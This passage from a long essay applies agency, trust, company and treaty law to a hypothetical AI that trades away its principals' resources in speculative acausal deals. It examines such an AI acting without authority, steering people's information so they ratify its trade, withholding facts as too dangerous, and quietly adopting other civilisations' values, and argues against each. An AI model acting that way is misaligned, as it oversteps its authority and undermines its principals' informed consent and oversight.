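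The most disputed rule is that ratification relates back, meaning that the law treats the act as authorised from the start. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert made an offer to a company, and someone without authority accepted it in the company's name. Lambert withdrew the offer, and only then did the company ratify the acceptance. The English Court of Appeal held Lambert to the contract because the ratification took effect from the time of the acceptance, before he withdrew. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, reports that Lord Justice Fry later called the case "remarkable" and saw practical and legal difficulties in it. In 1925 Justice Isaacs, dissenting in the High Court of Australia, said that the case was not good law. The American rule in section 4.05 instead lets the third party withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies.

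English courts have set their own limit on ratification. In *Dibbins v Dibbins* (1896), a surviving partner could buy a dead partner's share only by giving notice within a fixed time. The notice was given without authority, and the court held that ratifying it after the deadline did not make it valid.

These disputes are about fairness. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding, while the third party may be giving up other opportunities. She sees the doctrine as a compromise between respecting the principal's consent and protecting the third party. Distant civilisations cannot withdraw or demand an answer, and they will never hear about a ratification. Because the doctrine can do so little to protect them, there is little reason to weaken the requirement that people consent with knowledge of the facts.

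Relation back also cannot change what a civilisation foresaw. If the civilisation forecast that people would approve, those who accept the theory have a reason to approve, though they may still refuse.

### "They will approve later"

An AI might trade without permission and say that people will ratify the trade once they understand it. Even if that forecast is correct, the AI has no authority when it acts. Actual authority depends on what the principal has already conveyed, and managers who will change their minds next year have not yet conveyed anything. By acting on its forecast, the AI uses up an option that belongs to the principal.

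The forecast that the company would agree also weakens the AI's excuse for not asking. If the company would agree as soon as it heard the reasons, the AI can explain them and wait a day. If it would agree only after ten years of argument, it does not agree now. Whether any actual person has consented is also a separate question from what idealised, fully informed humans would want, which is the standard some philosophers appeal to.

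It also matters who "they" are. DeMott explains that in the United States a principal can ratify only if it existed when the agent acted, and English law requires it to have had legal capacity then as well. A company therefore cannot ratify a contract that its promoters made in its name before they had formed it. People born a century from now would be in the same position. They might be grateful for the trade, but they could not supply the authority that the AI lacked. (Some acts lie beyond ratification altogether, because the body in question never had the power to do them.)

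Strictly, the company cannot ratify the AI's act either, because section 4.03 limits ratification to acts by agents or people who purport to be agents, and the law regards the AI as a tool. The spending is already the company's own, so only the company's conduct toward the people it serves can still be approved. Trust law has a rule for a similar kind of approval. Under section 1009 of the Uniform Trust Code, beneficiaries who ratify a breach of trust give up their claim against the trustee, unless they did not know their rights or the material facts, or the trustee obtained their approval by improper conduct.

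### Approval after the resources have gone

Ratification normally decides whether a deal stands. It has much less effect once the 10 units are gone, because refusing would leave people no richer than agreeing. Courts often infer ratification when a principal keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, but here nobody on Earth receives a benefit they could return.

Approval would mainly help the company, which would no longer have to replace the 10 units. It could also give the AI implied permission for the next trade, so people who forgive one trade should say clearly whether they permit another.

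Suppose people discover the project when one more unit would complete it. They might provide it to avoid wasting the other 9, rather than because they like the trade. Section 4.02 covers this kind of reluctant approval. In an illustration based on a 1907 California case, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal claims the money in the bankruptcy, which treats the loan as valid but does not release the agent from liability. In the same way, people could finish the project and still hold the company responsible for starting it. French and Belgian law go further and let a principal ratify while expressly reserving all claims against the agent.

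### Approval that the AI has influenced

If people get their news and advice from the AI, it can help to make its prediction of their approval true, perhaps without lying, by choosing which arguments they hear and in what order. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes the approval that excuses a disloyal agent as "knowing and uncoerced". Influence of this kind is not quite coercion, but English courts have long worried about it. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave almost all her property to its head. The sisterhood's rules discouraged members from seeking outside advice. The court was prepared to presume undue influence, even though nobody had deceived her. She lost her claim to recover the property because she did nothing for about six years after leaving, when she was free of the influence and could get advice.

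The case suggests that approval of the AI's trade should count only if it comes from people who have had time away from the AI's persuasion and have heard from critics whom neither the AI nor the company chose. This is hard to arrange if nearly everyone relies on the same system, but the rule that agents cannot authorise themselves would mean little if they could simply persuade their principals to authorise them.

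Some facts may be too difficult for anyone to follow, but this need not prevent consent. Patients agree to operations without understanding the chemistry of the anaesthetic, though they need to know what might go wrong, how sure the doctors are and what the alternatives are. People could likewise accept a trade based on a theory they cannot follow, if they know that they cannot follow it and that many experts think it mistaken. Section 8.06 allows principals to say that they do not want to know something, but the agent may not make that choice for them.

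Facts that are dangerous to disclose are harder to deal with. Finnveden worries that people might learn too much too early, and an AI could say that a full explanation would ruin the trade or expose humanity to a threat. When evidence is secret, a judge can hear trustees in private or appoint a representative to see it on behalf of those who cannot. Similarly, the AI could put its case to a small panel sworn to secrecy and advised by independent experts. If the AI says that not even a panel may know, no human can consent to the trade beforehand or approve it afterwards, and the AI should keep the 10 units.

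## Acts that nobody could authorise: companies, councils and states

A principal who learns the facts can usually adopt, or ratify, what an agent did without permission, but only if the principal had the power to do it. Rachael, as an adult, may buy batteries, a hotel or a railway, so she can ratify almost any purchase Sam makes in her name. Companies and councils exist only because a charter or statute created them, and there may be things they have no power to do. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". Nobody in the organisation has the power to do it, so nobody can authorise an agent to do it or ratify it afterwards.

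### A railway in Belgium

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company was an English manufacturer. Its memorandum of association, the document that founded it, listed its permitted activities as making, selling and hiring out railway carriages and wagons, and carrying on business as mechanical engineers and general contractors. The directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

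In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that the contract was void because making carriages is a different business from building railways. Riche relied on the words "general contractors", but Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, took them to cover only the sort of contract that mechanical engineers make. A wider reading would have allowed the company to make any contract, and listing its purposes would have been pointless.

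Riche also argued that the shareholders had approved the contract. Lord Cairns answered that even unanimous approval would make no difference. Parliament required the list partly to protect outsiders, such as someone who might lend the company money a year later believing that it made railway carriages. The existing shareholders could waive their own protection but not outsiders'. If future generations have a claim on the 100 units, as some people propose, the same objection might apply to the AI's trade even if everyone now alive voted for it.

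### Hammersmith's bets on interest rates

The doctrine's most expensive modern case, *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), was about interest-rate swaps that the council had been making since December 1983. The council also owed £390 million in March 1989, but nobody doubted that those loans were lawful. In the House of Lords, Lord Templeman explained that a council, though elected, "is not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised.

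In a simple swap, two parties pay each other interest at different rates on an imaginary loan. Suppose the loan is £10 million, a bank pays a council a fixed 10 per cent, and the council pays the bank the market rate. The council gains £200,000 in a year when the market rate is 8 per cent and loses £500,000 in a year when it is 15 per cent.

Hammersmith entered into 592 swaps on notional loans totalling £6,052 million, more than fifteen times its actual debt. It was betting throughout that interest rates would fall. Its elected members did not know what the finance department was doing. The Audit Commission, which oversaw council audits, learned of the scale of the swaps in 1988, when a banker who had just joined Goldman Sachs in London telephoned to ask about such a large customer. Interest rates then rose from about 8 per cent to 15.

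The council's auditor asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful. The banks conceded that purely speculative swaps were beyond the council's powers, but defended those that helped it manage its existing debts. A statute let councils do whatever was "incidental to" their functions, and the Court of Appeal thought some of the swaps might qualify. Lord Templeman held that none did. Parliament had empowered councils to borrow, but a bet on interest rates was not incidental to borrowing just because a winning bet would help to pay the interest. Parliament had expressly allowed building societies, which take savings and lend to home buyers, to make swaps, but had not done so for councils.

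The AI's claim to implied authority faces the same objection, but the company could remove it by giving express permission. Hammersmith's councillors could not have authorised the swaps even by a unanimous vote.

The banks also argued that the borough was a corporation made up of its inhabitants, distinct from the council, and that it had all the powers of a natural person. Lord Templeman called this "not so much arcane as absurd". The inhabitants of a borough can act together only through a body such as the council, and they don't gain new powers by acting through one that lacks them. The same objection would apply if someone defended the AI by arguing that limits on the company are irrelevant because humanity as a whole is free to trade with anyone it likes.

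Because the swaps were void, Hammersmith escaped a crippling loss and the banks could not collect. Some 137 councils had used swaps, most of them modestly, and more than 200 lawsuits followed. By one estimate the banks wrote off £600 million. They had not been obviously careless. According to the House of Lords' *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), people in the market had thought councils were financially secure and assumed they had the power to enter into swaps.

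Nobody could keep a windfall, though. *Simple Interest Only?* recounts that Westdeutsche, a German bank, paid Islington council £2.5 million up front in June 1987. Islington had to return what it had not already repaid, but with only simple interest.

The result was harsh on the banks and lucky for the most reckless council, but it protected the people the limit was meant to protect. Hammersmith's residents had never agreed to bet on interest rates, and without the rule they would have had to pay for the bets through higher taxes or poorer services.

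### Why companies lost the limit

Company law moved away from the doctrine because it mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The memorandum was a public document, and the courts treated everyone who dealt with a company as having read it. In *Re Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd* (1953), a company whose purpose was to make gowns had switched to making veneered panels. A supplier sold it coke for fuel, which a gown factory could also have used, but the company had ordered the coke on notepaper that described it as a maker of panels. The court held that the supplier should have realised the order was for a business outside the company's powers, so it could not claim its money when the company failed.

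By then the doctrine did little for shareholders either. Lawyers had learned to write memoranda that listed almost every conceivable business, so the limit seldom stopped directors from doing what they wanted. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company's purposes are unlimited unless its own constitution restricts them. Even then, an outsider can enforce a contract that breaches the restriction, and the directors who ignored it must answer to the company, much as Sam had to answer to Rachael.

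Shareholders can bear this risk more easily than ratepayers because they chose to invest, can sell, and normally lose no more than they put in. Ratepayers would have to move to escape their council's debts, and the council can tax them to pay for its mistakes.

The contrast between companies and public bodies is only partial. On the day of the Hammersmith judgment, the government told Parliament that someone who lends money to a council need not ask whether the council has power to borrow, and is entitled to repayment (Hansard, 1991). Parliament had not extended this protection to parties to swaps. The Localism Act 2011 later gave English councils a general power to do what individuals may do, subject to other statutory limits.

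English charitable companies are an exception to the rule for companies. If one acts outside its purposes, the Companies Act protects an outsider who did not know it was a charity, or who gave full value "in money or money's worth" without knowing that it was exceeding its powers. A person who accepts a gift from a company they know to be a charity is not protected.

This exception matters for the 100 units, because a fund for humanity would probably have to be charitable. If the AI bought electricity for its project, the supplier would be safe, since it gave full value and had no reason to ask what the electricity was for. A distant civilisation that modelled the fund accurately would know it was a charity. The civilisation may have done something very valuable for humans in return, but nobody could prove this to a court.

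### Signing for a whole country

The closest legal model for an AI that commits humanity is an official who commits a whole people. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers such commitments with rules that resemble agency law. Under article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their states to treaties by virtue of their office. Other people normally need "full powers", a document that names them as the state's representative, unless the circumstances show that the states meant to do without one. If someone without this authority signs, the signature has no legal effect under article 8 unless the state later confirms it.

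Article 46 covers officials who have the right office but break their own country's rules about making treaties. The state is still bound unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith.

Few breaches meet this test. In 1975 Nigeria's head of state signed a declaration that fixed part of the maritime boundary with Cameroon. Nigeria later said that its constitution had required its Supreme Military Council's approval. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that Nigeria was bound, because a head of state appears to have authority and states do not have to keep themselves informed about each other's constitutional law.

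These rules depend on recognised offices. When a foreign minister signs, other governments know that the minister ordinarily acts for the state, and which government can confirm or disown an unauthorised signature. No office carries the power to sign for humanity, so the AI and its company would be like the unauthorised person in article 8. Their position would be worse, because there is no world government to confirm what they did.

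### Ukraine's bonds

A state can also commit its people by an ordinary commercial contract. In 2013 Ukraine borrowed $3 billion from Russia by issuing bonds under English law. It did not repay them in December 2015, and the Law Debenture Trust Corporation, which held the claim for Russia, sued in London. Ukraine argued that, because its own laws limited its borrowing, it had lacked the capacity to issue the bonds and its finance minister had lacked the authority to sign. It also argued that Russia had forced it into the deal.

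In *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument about capacity, because a state that the British government recognises has full capacity in English law, whatever its own constitution provides. The Court of Appeal had earlier reasoned, according to a law firm's article on JD Supra, that only statute can restrict what a legal person can do in English law, and that no statute restricts a foreign state.

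Local councils, including foreign ones, have no such freedom. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that swaps made by two Norwegian municipalities were void because Norwegian law gave the municipalities no power to make them.

Ukraine's borrowing limit was still relevant to the minister's authority. But the president, the cabinet and the minister had all acted as if the loan complied with Ukrainian law, and the corporation had no reason to think otherwise. The minister therefore had apparent authority, and Ukraine would be bound even if he had broken that law.

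Ukraine had more success with its argument about force. English law lets a party escape a contract if illegitimate pressure helped to bring it about. The majority held that restrictions on trade do not count as illegitimate pressure, because states use them all the time, but that threats of military force might. They left that question for a trial, at which the corporation would have to prove that any such threats had not contributed to Ukraine's decision. Lord Carnwath would have let Ukraine rely on the economic pressure as well, because he saw it and the threats as one course of action.

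The decision about force suggests that a deal made under threat doesn't bind even a party with full capacity to make it. Suppose the AI had given up the 10 units because it predicted that some civilisation would otherwise destroy things that humans value. People could disown that concession even if they had the power to make it and the AI had the authority. They would also have a practical reason to do so, because a civilisation that can predict who gives in has little to gain from threatening those who don't.

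### Debts that a people inherits

If a minister's signature can bind a country, it can bind citizens who were children at the time or who lived under a dictator. *The Dilemma of Odious Debts* (Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson, 2007) explains that under international law a new government inherits the old one's debts, however the old one came to power. Corazon Aquino, an elected president of the Philippines, could not disown the debts of the dictator she replaced. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that public debts should lapse after 34 years, his estimate of how much longer the average 21-year-old would live, but the scheme is unworkable because generations overlap.

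The best-known case in which a country did escape such a commitment came from Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco seized power there in 1917 and borrowed from the Royal Bank of Canada before fleeing two years later. Britain took up the bank's claim, and William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, arbitrated it in 1923. Taft rejected Costa Rica's argument that an illegitimate government could not bind its successors, but he refused to order repayment because the bank knew that Tinoco would use the money to support himself abroad.

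In 1927 the Russian jurist Alexander Sack drew on this and earlier episodes to define "odious" debts, which a later government could repudiate. Under his definition, a debt is odious if a despotic government took out the loan, the loan did not serve the country's needs, and the lender knew that it would not. Ludington, Gulati and Brophy (2010) point out that the Tinoco case supports the conditions about the loan's purpose and the lender's knowledge, but not the one about despotism.

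Buchheit and colleagues doubt that the world will ever agree on which governments are odious, so they look to agency law. They treat the country and its population over time as the principal and the government as the agent. Normally the principal bears the risk that an agent is dishonest, since trade would be very slow if every lender had to check with the principal. But a lender who can see that something is wrong must investigate.

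In a 1982 New York case, the treasurer of Anaconda, a large company, signed a guarantee of another firm's debts. The court held that Anaconda was not bound, because companies do not normally guarantee the debts of strangers and the creditor should have asked questions. If the treasurer had instead pretended to borrow money for Anaconda and then stolen it, Anaconda would probably have had to repay it.

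DeMott (2007), in *Agency by Analogy*, finds this account less simple than it looks. The state owes the money, not its people, just as a company owes its debts and its shareholders do not. If the people are the principal, it is unclear which people that includes, since some may have supported the dictator or profited from the loan, and the population changes from year to year. It is also unclear which of them could ratify what the government did. A court could not divide the debt according to how much support the government had, because in agency law a principal is either bound or not.

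Lawyers can avoid most of DeMott's objections by treating the state as the principal. Humanity has no equivalent entity, so the objections are even stronger for an AI acting on humanity's behalf.

The AI's trade would not be an odious debt in Sack's sense, because no despot ordered it, and the AI stole nothing and hoped to benefit the people whose resources it used. But like the Anaconda guarantee, the trade should make the other side ask whether the agent is allowed to make it, because it gives a principal's property to strangers for no visible return.

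### The bed of Lake Michigan

The limits on capacity described so far came from a higher authority, such as Parliament in Hammersmith's case. American courts have also found a limit on what a state legislature can do with property it undoubtedly controls. In 1869 Illinois granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including Chicago's harbour. The legislature repealed the grant four years later.

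In *Illinois Central Railroad v Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court upheld the repeal by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that the state held the lake bed in trust for the public, who needed the water for navigation, commerce and fishing. The legislature could grant small parcels for wharves and piers, which help people use the harbour, and other parcels if their loss would not substantially impair what remained. But it could not give up control of the whole harbour, just as it could not give up its power to keep the peace. Any such grant was at least revocable. Lawyers now call this the public trust doctrine.

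The dissenting judges saw an ordinary contract in which the railroad had accepted the legislature's terms. They thought the public needed no special rule to protect it, because the state could still regulate the harbour. Their view has some force, since a later legislature could also abuse a power to take back what an earlier one had sold. The doctrine's limits are also unclear. The Supreme Court has since treated it as a matter of state law, and states differ over what property it covers.

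Field's distinction between a parcel and the harbour is still useful for the AI's trade. If the 100 units are one year's budget and another 100 will arrive next year, spending 10 of them resembles granting a large parcel. People lose something, but they still control what remains and can decide differently next time. An AI that promised distant civilisations a tenth of everything humans would ever produce would be giving away something more like the harbour, because it would have decided a large question about how later generations should live.

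### What humanity could not give away

Nobody has authority over humanity as Parliament had over Hammersmith council. One could extend the reasoning in the Ukraine case to argue that a body with no superior has full capacity. One could equally argue that humanity has no capacity at all, because it is not a legal person. Either way, the ordinary doctrine of ultra vires does not supply a limit, so any limit must come from morality or from rules that people make for themselves.

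Under article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. The bans on slavery and genocide are standard examples. By the same principle, if an AI agreed to enslave some people in exchange for enormous benefits elsewhere, no government could authorise the deal and no majority could ratify it. The moral reason is that a majority has no right to trade away other people's freedom.

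Money, energy and computing time are different, because people give them away every day. The most relevant precedent for them is the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) vests the rights to the seabed's minerals in "mankind as a whole" and has an International Seabed Authority act on mankind's behalf. The minerals are "not subject to alienation", so nobody may sell them or give them away where they lie, but a miner who has brought them up may sell them under the Authority's rules.

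A treaty about AI could similarly let an AI spend some of the energy a power station produces on speculative projects, but forbid it to transfer the station or pledge its future output. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States has never joined the seabed convention.

The fund's founders could write into its charter, without waiting for a treaty, that it has no power to commit more than a small share of its income to parties nobody can contact. This would work best if the fund were a charity or a public body, because limits on an ordinary company's powers have little effect on outsiders.

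A limit on the fund's capacity is harder for an AI to get around by persuasion than an instruction is. An AI that influences what people read and hear might persuade the fund's managers to lift an instruction or ratify a trade. If the trade were beyond the fund's capacity, their approval would have no legal effect. The AI would have to get the charter changed, and the founders could make that slow and require a court's consent. The same delay would frustrate people who had come to favour a trade for good reasons, so a limit on capacity makes most sense for commitments that are very large or irreversible.

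### Counterparts who cannot be surprised

Outsiders need protection from limits in a charter or a constitution, as they do from a manager's private instructions, because they are unlikely to know about them. The firm that supplied the coke could not be expected to study a gown maker's memorandum, or Cameroon to follow changes in Nigeria's constitution. The protection also makes trade cheaper for everyone, since outsiders spend less on lawyers.

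Accurate predictors do not need it. Leading barristers advised in the 1980s that councils could lawfully use swaps to manage their debts, and they were wrong. A bank that could have predicted Lord Templeman's judgment would have known not to rely on that advice. A civilisation that can predict the AI is in the same position, because it has to take account of the fund's charter as well as the AI's instructions. A breach of the charter would be manifest to such a civilisation, in the terms of article 46.

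Some civilisations will predict badly and may give something up expecting a return that never comes. They are more like the real banks, which made an understandable mistake. But the courts left the banks with the loss, because otherwise the residents would have had to pay for something nobody had the power to do in their name. People on Earth should arguably have at least as much protection as the residents of Hammersmith.

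A better argument for giving the fund wide powers is that narrow ones could harm humanity itself. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that the Hammersmith decision had considerably damaged the City of London's reputation among those who had made swaps in good faith. Buchheit and colleagues likewise warn that a vague rule about odious debts could make lenders reluctant to lend to any government. If distant civilisations that trade by prediction can foresee that humans have no power to make large commitments, they may leave humans out, and humans would lose whatever such trades are worth.

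That is a real drawback if the theory behind acausal trade is right. It gives people a reason to choose wider powers for themselves, after comparing the possible gains with the risk of a ruinous commitment, but it doesn't justify an AI acting as if they had already chosen.

Limiting the fund's powers also has a different downside when agents cooperate through correlated decisions, because no one is deciding whether to rely on those powers. If similar agents elsewhere reason as humans do, a human decision to limit the fund is evidence that they are limiting theirs. Humans would then receive less help from them, but fewer AIs anywhere would give away important assets by mistake.

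## Loyalty when a deal serves both sides

The company's AI can wrong the people it serves even if the fund's charter permits trades with distant civilisations and the company has authorised it to make them, because anyone who holds a power for others owes them loyalty as well as obedience. Under section 8.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the job.

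The battery supplier profits from Sam's order, and Rachael has no complaint about that, since nearly every trade benefits both sides. Likewise, the AI does not betray anyone merely by spending 10 units in a way that distant civilisations like. Judges worry when the agent has a personal stake in the deal or is also working for the other side.

### Conflicts and profits

If the battery supplier gave Sam a free holiday for placing the order, Sam would breach section 8.02, even if the batteries were good and cheap. That section bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. Under section 8.03 he may not sell Rachael his own tyres or negotiate with her on behalf of another seller, and under section 8.04 he may not help a rival station while he works for hers. Rachael can release him from any of these duties by giving informed consent.

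Trustees have a similar duty. Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*, requires a trustee to manage the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". A beneficiary can cancel a deal in which the trustee had a conflicting personal interest, unless the trust document, a court or the beneficiary approved it. The law presumes a conflict if the trustee deals with a spouse, a sibling or a company in which the trustee has a significant interest.

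English lawyers usually state two rules, that a fiduciary must avoid unauthorised conflicts of interest and must not keep unauthorised profits. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have obtained the lease. Lord King admitted that this might seem hard on the trustee, but he reasoned that if trustees could take a lease for themselves whenever a landlord refused to renew, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

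In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a family trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a struggling private company. Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the beneficiaries, worked out how to reorganise the company. The trust would not buy the extra shares they needed, so they bought them with their own money and carried out the plan. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. The House of Lords still ordered the men, by three votes to two, to give up their profit, because they had found the opportunity while representing the trust. Boardman received generous payment for his work.

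A deal that looks good for both sides can go badly. CALI's *Duty of Loyalty*, a chapter of a trusts textbook, reprints a Missouri case about a grocer named Snyder who sold a store to a friend's family trust for $403,000. The friend's son, who had no experience in the business, would manage it. A large Wal-Mart was about to open nearby, but Snyder assured the family that sales would soon recover and that the son was ready after less than six months' training. Snyder became the trust's trustee the day before the sale closed. Sales fell by an average of 17 per cent, and Snyder later opened another store in the area despite having agreed not to compete. The court held that he breached his duty, even though the parties had negotiated the sale before he became trustee.

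In our example, the company may be in Snyder's position. If it sells the fund the computing time for the AI's project, it profits whether or not the civilisations do anything in return. The AI takes no salary, but training might have given it a slight preference for a universe containing more systems like itself. If many of the distant civilisations consist of such systems, helping them would serve that preference, and the AI might sincerely overestimate what humans would get back.

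### Sole interest or best interest

Many lawyers call the American version of this rule "no further inquiry", because once a beneficiary shows the trustee had a personal stake, the court doesn't ask whether the deal was fair. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, argues that the rule often harms the people it should protect. He would still presume such a deal was wrong, but let the trustee prove it was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

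Langbein imagines a trust that must sell a Monet to pay taxes. The trustee sends it to a public auction and would pay more than anyone else. Under the strict rule the trustee can't safely bid, because a beneficiary could later claim any profit on the painting. The trust therefore has to accept a lower price.

Langbein also describes a New York case from 1946, *In re Kilmer's Will*. The executors of an estate had a good offer for a building from an investor named Cohen. Ely, one of the executors, thought the Woolworth company would pay more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the building at Cohen's price if both buyers dropped out. Both did, and Ely had to buy it. Years later some of the beneficiaries had the sale cancelled, although the judge had no doubt that it was honest and the price fair. Langbein thinks executors will learn from the case not to try so hard to get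 a better price.

Langbein argues that the strict rule made more sense when judges adopted it some two centuries ago. Trust courts were very poor at establishing facts, and a dishonest trustee could easily hide what had happened. Modern courts can compel disclosure, and trustees keep better records. Courts already consider the beneficiaries' best interest when a trustee asks them to approve a deal in advance, so Langbein sees no reason why they couldn't do so after the deal is made.

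Legislators have accepted something like this for certain agents. An article on JD Supra quotes a uniform act on powers of attorney, under which an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits". The article describes this as watering down the fiduciary principle.

Melanie Leslie defends the strict rule in her reply to Langbein in the William & Mary Law Review (2005). In *Trusting Trustees* (2005), she argues that beneficiaries need more protection than shareholders. Beneficiaries cannot sell and leave, may be children, often cannot see what the trustee is doing, and have no share price that would signal trouble.

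Her other argument is about self-deception. In *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves* (2010), she quotes a Suffolk University trustee whose lobbying firm had a $10,000-a-month contract with the university, and who told reporters, "There is no conflict." She also describes Ezra Merkin, who chaired Yeshiva University's investment committee and placed millions of dollars of its money in a hedge fund he controlled. According to New York's attorney general, Merkin then quietly entrusted the money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Merkin also sat on the investment committee of a Jewish charity, the UJA Federation, but its rules stopped directors from managing its money. A general duty to be fair might not have stopped him from managing it, because his colleagues could easily have thought that investing with him was fair.

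The strict rule also permits good deals, as long as the trustee asks first. In Leslie's example, a trustee who is an accountant wants the trust to hire his own firm. He can explain this to the beneficiaries or a court and get their approval. If he hires the firm without asking, charging the normal market rate is no defence.

Langbein seems right about the Monet, since a public auction leaves good evidence of what happened. But his reasons for relaxing the rule do not extend to acausal trade, because they depend on modern courts being able to find out the facts, and no court could find out whether a distant civilisation exists or what it has done. If the company had sold the fund computing time for the project, it would probably lose under his test too, because it would have to prove that the trade was in people's best interest. Leslie's reasons fit the AI's trade well, because most people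 can neither follow what the AI is doing nor leave the fund.

Charities have a further problem, because when a charity makes a deal with one of its own board members, nobody acting for the charity has a financial reason to refuse bad terms. Leslie suggests that the board should have to show that such a deal beats the market, perhaps by 20 per cent. That wouldn't work for the AI's trade, which has no market price. Section 802 offers a better solution by letting a court appoint a special fiduciary to decide on a deal that the trustee is too conflicted to judge. The company could similarly leave the decision to people who neither profit from computing time nor rely on the AI for advice.

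### Acting for two principals

So far the conflict has been between duty and self-interest, but an agent can also owe duties to both sides of a deal. CALI gives the example of Lionel, who is trustee of one trust for Isabella and another for Carlton. Isabella's trust owns an apartment building worth $2 million, and Carlton's trust needs an investment. Lionel sells the building to Carlton's trust for $2 million, and its value later rises to $3 million.

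Lionel has made nothing for himself, so the court will look at whether the sale was fair. Section 802 likewise allows deals between two trusts with the same trustee if they are fair to the beneficiaries. Since the price matched the building's value at the time, Isabella probably has no claim to the extra million.

Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction owes each of them the same honesty and disclosure that Sam owes Rachael when he asks for her approval. The agent must also tell each side that it acts for the other. These duties protect both sides from deceit, but neither side has an agent working only to get it the best terms. An estate agent who acts for both buyer and seller cannot push the price up for the seller without letting down the buyer.

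The distant civilisations are not the AI's principals in law, because they never appointed it and cannot control it. The AI also could not make the disclosures to them that section 8.06 requires. But an agent can be disloyal even if it has only one principal. If Sam gives Rachael's tyres to a stranger because he thinks the stranger deserves them, he has used her property for someone else's purposes, which section 8.05 forbids.

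### A concession or a change of allegiance

Oesterheld's proposal makes an AI's loyalty hard to judge, because he recommends that all the cooperating parties pursue one weighted sum of everyone's values. An AI that does so may still be working entirely for humans, who gain if the other parties do the same, or it may have started to care about other civilisations' values for their own sake.

Trustees may help an outsider if they do it for the beneficiaries. In 1975 the trustees of the pension fund for New York City's teachers bought bonds from the city, which was close to bankruptcy and could hardly borrow elsewhere. A federal court upheld the purchase in *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (1978) because the city was the fund's main source of money and the trustees had acted to keep its contributions coming, rather than to rescue the city for its own sake.

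The same test can distinguish two versions of our AI. Suppose it can spend 10 units on hospitals, which are worth 10 to humans, or on a project that is worth 30 to a distant civilisation and nothing directly to humans. It expects that if it chooses the project, humans will also receive benefits worth 15 from elsewhere. An AI that serves only humans compares 15 with 10 and chooses the project.

Another AI has adopted a compromise goal that gives human values a weight of 0.6 and the civilisation's values a weight of 0.4. It scores the hospitals at 0.6 × 10 = 6. It scores the project at 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the civilisation plus 0.6 × 15 = 9 for the expected return, for a total of 21. It also chooses the project, so nobody could tell the two AIs apart by what they did.

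Now both AIs learn that their decisions are much less correlated with others' decisions than they had thought, so the expected return falls from 15 to 2. The first AI goes back to the hospitals, because 2 is less than 10. The second still scores the project at 13.2 and the hospitals at 6, and would choose the project even if it expected no return. The first AI was making a concession to get something for humans, while the second now works partly for someone else.

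Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates and how that deliberation is connected with what the fiduciary does. They add that a fiduciary whose commitment to a person proves too flimsy has not been loyal to that person. On their view, lawyers have a reason to care about the difference between the two AIs even while both make the same choice, because the second may already be disloyal.

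A loyal AI need not calculate before every act whether it benefits humans. Suppose the trustees of two neighbouring farms agree to share water according to need. One of them will sometimes send water next door when her own beneficiaries could have used it, but she is still loyal if they can expect to gain from the agreement over the years. An AI could likewise follow Oesterheld's weighted sum as a working rule, and drop it if the policy overall stopped being good for humans. This fits Oesterheld's preference for an AI that reasons its way to the compromise and could stop if nobody else was there.

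However, a civilisation that trades by prediction may prefer the second AI. The first might back out when its expectations change, but the second has no reason to, because it really cares about the civilisation's values. Humans might therefore get the best terms from an AI that no longer works only for them. That could be a good bargain, and people could knowingly choose to build such an AI, but the AI shouldn't make that choice for them. If Sam thought that also taking a job with Rachael's supplier would get her better prices, he would have to ask her.

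The Uniform Trust Code gives a trustee equally little room to redefine the job. The New Mexico Legislature's text defines the "interests of the beneficiaries" as those provided in the terms of the trust, and no terms can override the requirement that the trust be for the beneficiaries' benefit. *Trusting Trustees* reports that courts will enforce a specific exception to the duty of loyalty but not a general waiver. The fund's founders could permit a particular kind of compromise with other civilisations, but they should not expect a court to enforce a clause letting the AI serve whomever it likes.

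### Moral views at the beneficiaries' expense

The second AI could also argue that, because many people care about strangers, an AI that promotes human values should help distant beings even if it gets nothing back. English courts have considered how far trustees may act on this kind of moral reasoning.

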